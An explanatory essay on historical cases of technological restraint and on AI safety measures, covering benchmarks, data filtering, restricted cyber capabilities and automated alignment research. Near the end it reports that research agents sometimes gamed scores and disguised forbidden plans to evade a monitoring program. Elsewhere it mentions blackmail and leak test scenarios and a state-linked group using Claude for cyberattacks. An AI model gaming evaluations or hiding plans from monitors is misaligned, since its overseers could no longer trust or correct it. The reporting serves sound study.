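The phase-out of CFCs is the clearest success. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these refrigerants could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a large seasonal ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later agreed to phase them out completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country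 has joined the protocol, and they have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals it controls.

Complying with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, was fairly cheap. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, could sell the replacements too. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country gained little by refusing to join. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

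Scientists could also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although factories had supposedly stopped making it. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Bostrom had expected that an imperfect ban on such chemicals would still limit the harm, and these few years of cheating did only limited harm.

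### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

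The pause lasted about seven months and probably did little harm. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. The feared hazards did not appear, and American officials began to relax their rules within a few years.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop briefly when few laboratories can do the work and everyone expects to restart. Funding agencies could also refuse grants to anyone who broke the rules. Asilomar is weaker evidence that a lasting ban could work, because that would have required researchers to give up the field.

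### Biological weapons

Joy took the American renunciation of biological weapons as his model for relinquishment. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, extended the renunciation to other countries. The Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work and employed tens of thousands of people.

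In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth but did not learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The convention has no system of routine inspections, and inspections would be difficult anyway, because equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. It probably still did some good. The United States stopped making biological weapons, and most other members seem to have kept their promise. But one violation matters much more than a violation of the CFC ban, because a single release of a contagious agent could start an epidemic.

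### Heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their children. Organisers of an international summit had said in 2015 that making such heritable edits would be irresponsible before scientists had resolved the safety questions. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none clearly permitted it.

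The experiment also produced a third child. Nobody is known to have repeated it, which is impressive because many fertility clinics and laboratories have most of the necessary skills. But the incentive has been fairly weak so far, since editing can still make unintended changes and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to study embryo editing, so the norm may become harder to maintain as the technique improves.

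### How common is restraint?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses some of the many less famous cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radioactive material for scattering over an enemy. Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas has said that his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further study.

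Maas thinks historians undercount restraint because a weapon that nobody built leaves few traces. When they find such a case, they may assume that the idea could never have worked. He is probably right, but his own list overcounts restraint because it includes technologies that also had practical drawbacks. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and had to carry heavy shielding, so safety was only one reason to cancel them. Maas says that electric cars declined in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring, but early batteries also gave electric cars a short range.

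The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, applies a stricter test: it looks for cases where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. The group's catalogue, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes only three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group has not yet examined.

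Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, concludes from the three cases that social norms can be very powerful, particularly when they support enforceable regulations. A few respected scientists can also strengthen or break a norm while a field is young. Climate scientists had largely avoided geoengineering until Paul Crutzen, an influential member of the field, published a paper on it in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

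Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone was really tempted. A country that replaced coal with nuclear power would have cleaner air, but the power company could not charge people for it. Giving up a benefit that mostly goes to others takes less self-control than giving up a profit.

### What the successes have in common

The four main cases differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| Case | Result | Alternative to the technology | Could outsiders detect violations? | Who could break the rules? |
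|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Almost complete phase-out | Affordable replacements | Yes, by sampling the air | A small number of producers |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers complied for about seven months | Other experiments during a short wait | Mostly, through publications and grants | A small group of specialist laboratories |
| Biological weapons | One enormous violation | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Rarely | Any state with a pharmaceutical industry |
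| Heritable genome editing | One known violation | Embryo screening in most cases | Only if someone revealed the birth | Many clinics and laboratories |

Alternatives seem to help but are not sufficient, since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still wanted biological ones. A clearer difference is that the first two cases had visible violations and few producers, while the third did not. But four cases cannot establish a cause, and policy partly determines these features. DuPont cut back its search for CFC substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and returned to it when regulation looked likely. The prospect of a ban can therefore help create the substitutes that make a ban practical.

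Timing may also matter. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Countries that ignore international norms seldom attract innovators, but they can copy a design once it exists. The argument fits the case of genome editing and is a good reason to act early. But governments can sometimes control an established technology too, as they did when they eliminated CFCs after half a century of use in refrigerators.

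### Is technology inevitable?

These cases bear on an old dispute about whether people can choose their technologies at all. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise leading studies of existential risk for treating dangerous technologies as inevitable. Scholars who make this assumption study how to survive a technology and neglect the companies, armies and governments that decide to build it. They also tend to dismiss bans and moratoria in favour of developing protective technologies first.

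Cremer and Kemp criticize Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain all important basic capabilities unless technological development stops. They also criticize the more sophisticated theory that military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies, so states will almost certainly build anything that offers a large strategic advantage.

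In response, Cremer and Kemp cite weather warfare. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention prohibited such methods, and research into them seems to have declined. Maas uses the same example, but it is limited evidence because American forces had already stopped the operation in 1972, after journalists exposed it, and nobody had shown that it gave them much of an advantage. Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence because nuclear weapons clearly work, although some of the countries that abandoned their programmes had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally.

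Delays of a few decades cannot refute Bostrom's conjecture, which concerns the very long run. He also supports giving up particular technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, so he does not think restraint is always hopeless. But Cremer and Kemp rightly point out that differential technology development requires people to slow some technologies relative to others, so anyone who thinks it is possible cannot reject a moratorium on the grounds that nobody can slow technology. They also ask how adjusting the speeds of many interlinked technologies around the world could be easier than banning one of them. Supporters can reply that speeding up a vaccine needs only one willing funder, but that reply does not apply to the technologies they want to delay.

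The belief that a technology is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who observe that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false. A government that expects its rivals to break an agreement has less reason to keep it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly making biological weapons too.

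The evidence therefore does not support the claim that every useful technology will arrive on schedule, but it does support some pessimism about restraint in cases without the features in the table. Maas adds in his Verfassungsblog essay that restraint was easier when a technology needed many years of work with no profitable products along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent in AI.

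### What it cost to close nuclear reactors

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the March 2011 Fukushima accident. Power companies replaced the lost nuclear power mainly with imported fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) investigates whether people died because they could not afford to heat their homes.

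The economists used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014. Before the accident, some regions got 44 percent of their electricity from nuclear power and others got none, so prices rose by different amounts. In the Tokyo region, they rose by 38 percent in four years. Prices also rose at different times, because the government had to approve each increase. The economists could therefore compare cities while allowing for changes that affected the whole country.

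A 10 percent rise in the price of electricity led households to use about 3 percent less of it two months later, with a clearer effect in winter. An extra hour below freezing raised a city's death rate for the month by about 0.028 percent compared with an hour of mild weather. This effect was about a third larger when electricity prices were 10 percent higher. The extra deaths were mainly from heart and circulatory disease. Neidell and colleagues calculated from these figures that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. The cities have 28 percent of Japan's population, so the national total would be more than 4,500 if other places responded similarly.

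By comparison, researchers expect radiation from the accident to cause about 130 deaths, and the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232. The total, 1,362, is slightly above the estimate for the 21 cities but far below the national one. The national figure is less certain, since people in small towns may heat their homes differently. The calculation also counts the whole price rise as an effect of the closures, although prices rose by 14 percent even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. But it leaves out deaths from any additional air pollution.

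Closing the reactors lowered the chance of another accident but could not undo the one at Fukushima, so Fukushima's death toll is not quite the right comparison. To outweigh 4,500 deaths, the closures would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years, which is very unlikely. But a worse accident was possible. During the Fukushima crisis, Japanese officials prepared a worst-case scenario in which people might have to leave the Tokyo area, where more than 30 million people live.

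Germany also closed reactors after Fukushima, and there the main harm came from air pollution. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, studied the closure of ten of the country's 17 reactors between 2011 and 2017. They used a machine learning model trained on hourly power plant data to estimate how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal-fired plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues then estimated the effects of the extra pollution and put the total cost at about $12 billion a year.

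More than 70 percent of this was the cost of early deaths. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study of nuclear power, cites their figure of 1,100 deaths a year, which implies that they valued each death at about $7.6 million, close to the value Shulman and Thornley used. The death figure comes from earlier research on how pollution affects mortality, not from observing individual deaths, so it is less direct than the Japanese estimate.

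*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), the published version of the study, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, lower than the earlier version did. Even €3 billion a year is hard to justify by the risk of accidents. The world had three major reactor accidents in roughly 15,000 reactor-years up to 2011. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 500 years, so an average accident would have to cost €1.5 trillion to make the closures worthwhile. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that Fukushima would cost about ¥21.5 trillion, or less than €200 billion.

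The United States kept its reactors but almost stopped building new ones. According to AI Impacts, reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those started in the 1960s, largely because of stricter and frequently changing safety rules. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of American electricity might have prevented about 20,000 deaths a year, and replacing natural gas about 2,000. Both estimates assume that better rules would have kept reactors affordable. Korzekwa points out that slow construction also stopped engineers from learning how to build reactors more cheaply and safely, so the harm from restraint can grow over time.

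### Medicines delayed and disasters avoided

Drug regulation gives evidence on both sides. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, many of whom had missing or shortened limbs. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), would not approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe.

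In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the law passed. He concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. But fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too, and some of the drugs that never reached the American market would have been useless.

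A later reform gives better evidence. From 1992 the FDA could charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which made approvals faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster approvals brought benefits equivalent to well over 100,000 years of life. Even if the reform was to blame for all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons, they estimated that the loss was at most about 56,000 years. Because the reform mostly shortened the time applications spent waiting, without lowering the standard of evidence, it shows that some delay protects nobody, but not that regulators should ask for less proof.

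The amount of proof regulators should require before approving a drug probably depends on the disease. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they found that regulators should accept roughly ten times the usual chance of approving a drug that does not work. For milder diseases, the usual standard could be too lenient.

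Korzekwa argues that regulators tend to be too cautious because people blame them for approving a harmful product but rarely for delaying a good one. Thalidomide's victims were visible, whereas patients who die waiting for a drug usually do not know it could have saved them. Governments treat rare catastrophes in almost the opposite way, so officials may spend too much effort preventing familiar harms and too little preventing unprecedented ones.

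The trials in AI Impacts' catalogue show how uncertain such estimates can be. Testing vaccines by deliberately infecting volunteers with Covid might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner. Korzekwa thinks this could have saved many thousands of lives, while the catalogue gives a range of 100,000 to a million. The number depends on how quickly factories could have produced doses after approval.

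### Catastrophes that did not happen

Economists can estimate the deaths caused by delaying a technology because such deaths are frequent and vary from place to place. They can sometimes estimate the benefits of restraint too. For thalidomide, they can compare the United States, which did not approve the drug, with West Germany, which allowed its sale. For CFCs, scientists understand the chemistry well enough to simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol. One simulation found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

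Neither method works for an unprecedented global catastrophe. We can't compare our world with one where the dangerous research continued, and nobody understands engineered pandemics as well as ozone chemistry. Suppose a ban on some line of virus research delays treatments and so causes 1,000 deaths a year. If it also removes a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, it saves 10,000 lives a year on average. If the chance was 1 in 10 million, it saves only 100. At either probability, the world would almost certainly go 50 years without such a pandemic, with or without the ban. Economists could count the deaths from delayed treatments, but they couldn't tell from those 50 years which probability was right.

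A list of measured costs will therefore tend to make restraint look worse than it is. But supporters of a ban still need to estimate its benefits, because otherwise they could use an imagined catastrophe to justify any cost.

These cases also don't show what would happen if all technology stopped advancing. In each one, people held back one technology or a small group while the rest kept improving, and they often used other technologies as substitutes. Chemists invented replacements for CFCs, and Japanese power companies restarted old fossil-fuel plants. A general halt would leave people with only the alternatives they already had, so they could lose much more than they would from many separate bans added together.

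## Can useful AI be built without its dangerous abilities?

Governments could phase out CFCs and let people keep their refrigerators, because the dangerous part was a chemical that manufacturers could replace. An AI model learns its abilities from large amounts of data and has no single dangerous part that developers could replace in the same way. The skill that lets it repair a company's software also lets it find ways to break into other people's software.

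Developers can still try to separate AI's usefulness from its dangers. Researchers can look for safety improvements that do not simply make models more capable. Engineers can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and companies can decide who may use its most dangerous abilities.

### Safety scores and general ability

Researchers measure AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. If models score higher on safety benchmarks mainly because they are more capable, a company can train a larger model and call the result safety progress. Critics call this safetywashing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how many safety benchmarks allow this.

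They took 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning, and collected the results of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then looked for the weighted sum of results on which the models differed most:

ability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. This one number accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything under 40 percent as low. Two benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

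In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative figure means more capable models tended to be less safe.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
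| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Refusing harmful requests in disguise | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinions back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks they examined tracked general ability closely. This can happen by accident, as it did with calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always claims confidence c and is right with frequency a, its score is:

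(c − a)² + a(1 − a)

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that assigns 60 percent confidence to its answers and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that assigns 99 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident but has a much better score of about 0.10. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that used only the first term.

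Truthfulness and moral knowledge still matter, but a high correlation suggests that they will improve anyway as models grow, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that growth will not solve. The bottom row of the table shows one of those problems. Models that knew more in general also knew more that could help someone make a weapon, much as one would expect from Nielsen's argument about dual use.

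### Measurements since 2024

Companies have long since replaced the models in that study, but later work also finds that many safety benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks that supposedly measured the same kind of safety often ranked the models differently. Rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on ability than to one another. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with ability was inverse.

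In one question from BBQ, a widely used test of bias, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

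They also found that models which refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones, so some of what looks like safety is a loss of usefulness. For example, a model that refuses to tell a poisoner what dose of a drug is dangerous may also refuse to tell a nurse.

AI agents, which use tools and take actions over many steps, raise a further problem, because an agent that knows more can also do more harm. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour as agents. Models with higher scores tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also tended to behave less safely in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safety, across 21 models). When the researchers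 expanded the group to 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, which is too weak to show much.

Their audit is also a warning about small samples and careless scoring. An apparent conflict between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, vanished when they tested 18. In another benchmark, models read records of agents' actions and label each one safe or unsafe. It uses a score called F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

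F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7 percent of the records unsafe, that is 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all of them could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose dangerous actions and compared this with their ratings for general quality. The correlation between quality and safety was only about 0.10. More capable models know more dangerous things, but they do not reliably behave more or less safely. Developers seem to have real control over how a model behaves, but much less over what it could do if misused.

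### Does alignment research speed up the danger?

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, use that freedom. Nielsen thinks much of their work has raised the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano, a researcher concerned about AI safety, began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and its success helped start a race towards more powerful systems.

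Nielsen expects the pattern to repeat. Customers, governments and the press want well-behaved products, so companies pay for alignment and use the revenue from those products to build more capable models. Armies and criminals can then adapt the same techniques to build models that obey them instead, while nobody earns much by protecting society from the new knowledge. He compares alignment researchers to a swimmer with weak arms who builds arm strength and forgets about swimming. Control over AI may be necessary for safety, but it is not the same as safety. He believes many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

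The usual reply is that companies would deploy the systems anyway. If so, alignment research makes them safer and hardly changes when they arrive. Nielsen himself describes a version of this view, in which superintelligence is inevitable, so people who care about safety should work on alignment.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether alignment work speeds up AI progress. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020, before applying RLHF to it, so poor behaviour did not prevent deployment. But few people outside the industry used it. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it produced convincing falsehoods. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later and became one of the most quickly adopted consumer products ever. Alignment work probably did speed up progress then, but further work may have less effect now that several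 rich companies are already competing.

Alignment research may be worth doing even if it brings powerful AI sooner. Suppose it cuts the chance that an advanced system escapes human control from 5 to 3 percent, but brings the system two years earlier, while defences against misuse arrive on their original date. If misuse carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year until those defences arrive, the two extra years add about 1 percentage point, so the research lowers the total risk. At 2 percent a year, they add about 4 points, so the research raises it. Nobody knows the real figures. Nielsen's argument is strongest against work that mainly makes a product easier to sell, and weakest against work on failures that customers would never notice.

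### Removing dangerous knowledge

Alignment trains a model not to use its dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. An alternative is to keep the model from acquiring it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dual-use biology from the data before training their models. The resulting models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, and no worse on unrelated tasks. They were also more than ten times as resistant to later training on the missing material as models with earlier kinds of safeguards.

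Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar experiment in 2025, in which they filtered material about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. This removed about a third of the model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge, with no noticeable loss on ordinary tasks. Filtering is only a partial safeguard, because it limits what a model learns in training but not everything it might be able to do later.

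These results support the idea that useful AI can be built without its dangerous abilities. Writing letters and checking tax returns doesn't require virology, even though Nielsen is right that nobody could have learned only the harmless half of quantum mechanics. A filtered model would be much less useful to specialists, such as a company that designs viruses for gene therapy and needs to know how they evade immunity. Developers could keep an unfiltered model for such customers, but safety would then depend again on controlling who can use it.

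Cyber abilities are harder to filter out, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one. Developers therefore rely heavily on restricting access to them.

### How long restricted access lasts

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group. A company can do this with a closed model because people can reach it only through the company's servers, where the company can watch for misuse, block requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can never recall the copies. Restricting a closed model therefore works only until an open one can do the same things.

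*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that the best open models trail the frontier in cyber skills by 4 to 7 months. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Open models from most of 2025 had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

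The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

If the same lag applied to Astra, open models would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027, but AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. A later British and American test suggests they had not yet done so. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that set a record for open models, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 also helped with offensive operations without refusing.

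A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If progress speeds up, the same lag means a bigger gap in ability.

Restricting access therefore mostly changes who gets an ability first. AISI calls the delay before everyone has an equivalent model a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models. Half a year is long enough to find and repair many flaws in a web browser that updates itself, but far too short to replace the old control systems in a water company or a hospital.

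### Attackers and defenders

How well defenders can use that time depends on how much AI helps them. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest for automated defence systems, the entrants' systems found 54 of the flaws that organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Claude carried out most of the work, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

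The measurements from 2026 mostly cover attack, and do not measure how much the same models help people find and repair flaws. The doubling time had already fallen from 8 months, AISI's estimate in November 2025, to 4.7 months, and the two closed models of April 2026 then exceeded both trends. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

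We can be fairly confident that AI has made attacks easier, but not that it has helped attackers more than defenders. Defenders get to use the best closed models first, and they can repair a flaw once for millions of users. But an attacker needs only one flaw that somebody missed. If defenders use their head start to repair 95 of the 100 flaws in a system, five remain, although these are probably the hardest to find. The balance between attackers and defenders also depends heavily on how quickly organisations install repairs, which depends more on staff and habits than on AI.

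### AI that repairs AI

Capable models may also help make other models safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Working in teams of five, they read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes and used the result to plan the next attempt.

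Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour it closed. If a model behaves well 60 percent of the time and training raises this to 90 percent, the method has closed 75 percent of the gap:

(0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75

They used several benchmarks for each fault and multiplied the results, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents found working methods for each of the ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, while human researchers closed 20 percent.

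The comparison with people is less impressive because its conditions favored the agents. The 28 researchers who took part had up to eight hours to propose a method but could not test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The safety training may also have reduced the models' abilities. The trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues still counted ability as preserved because their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

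Another of their experiments matters more for the future, because people may have to rely on weaker models to align stronger ones. Claude Sonnet 5 designed the training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on a test of alignment, compared with 72 percent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released.

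All this depends on a good test. Agents cannot correct a fault that nobody knows how to measure, and some faults may appear only after days of independent work. Feedback on ability is easier to get, so Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly.

The agents also sometimes cheated. Monitoring software caught 39 attempts among 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a lucky score, and one described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported.

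The monitors could catch such attempts partly because the agents wrote out their reasoning, including their reasons for cheating. That advantage may not last, as OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Using teams of agents may add to the problem. Research on Anthropic's alignment blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

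The 2.4 percent rate includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. If they caught four attempts in five, the true rate was 3 percent. If a later model's reasoning were so hard to follow that they caught only one in five, the same measured rate would mean a true rate of 12 percent.

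## What models say about the timing of advanced AI

Companies could give safety research more time by building capable AI systems more slowly, but that would also postpone any cures and higher incomes those systems might bring. Economists and philosophers have built models to weigh this tradeoff. Their results vary widely, partly because the researchers ask different questions. Some ask how much risk faster growth is worth. Others ask whether people can discover a technology's harms without using it, or whether waiting would make it safer.

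### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The economist Chad Jones, whose Russian roulette model treats each discovery as a small gamble with everyone's life, has applied similar reasoning to AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can choose how long to run it. He finds that it should continue as long as:

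v(c) < g/δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and their yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 today, and it rises as people get richer. With his figures, society should stop when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on γ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

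| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the yearly risks for illustration. With γ at 1, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 percent changes an average American's best choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all, because g/δ falls to 5, below the threshold of 6.

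Poorer people would accept more risk, because extra income is worth more to them. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption. By the same formula, they would want to run even the more dangerous AI for about five years.

Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently improves life. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for three possible improvements.

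| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite wealth at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 and we set today's welfare at 6 units a year, infinite wealth raises it only to 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, that gain would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. But with Jones's discounting of the future, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half the gain anyway, so the limit falls to 1 in 14, or 7.1 percent.

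Longer lives change the result because they keep their value as people get richer. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Many people would take some risk of dying early for another century of life.

However, Jones assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If ordinary medicine would also halve it, but 50 years later, the acceptable risk would fall from 29 to about 20 percent, with γ at 2 and his other values unchanged. If the delay were only 20 years, the acceptable risk would be about 12 percent. The case for taking the risk therefore depends partly on how much AI would speed up medicine.

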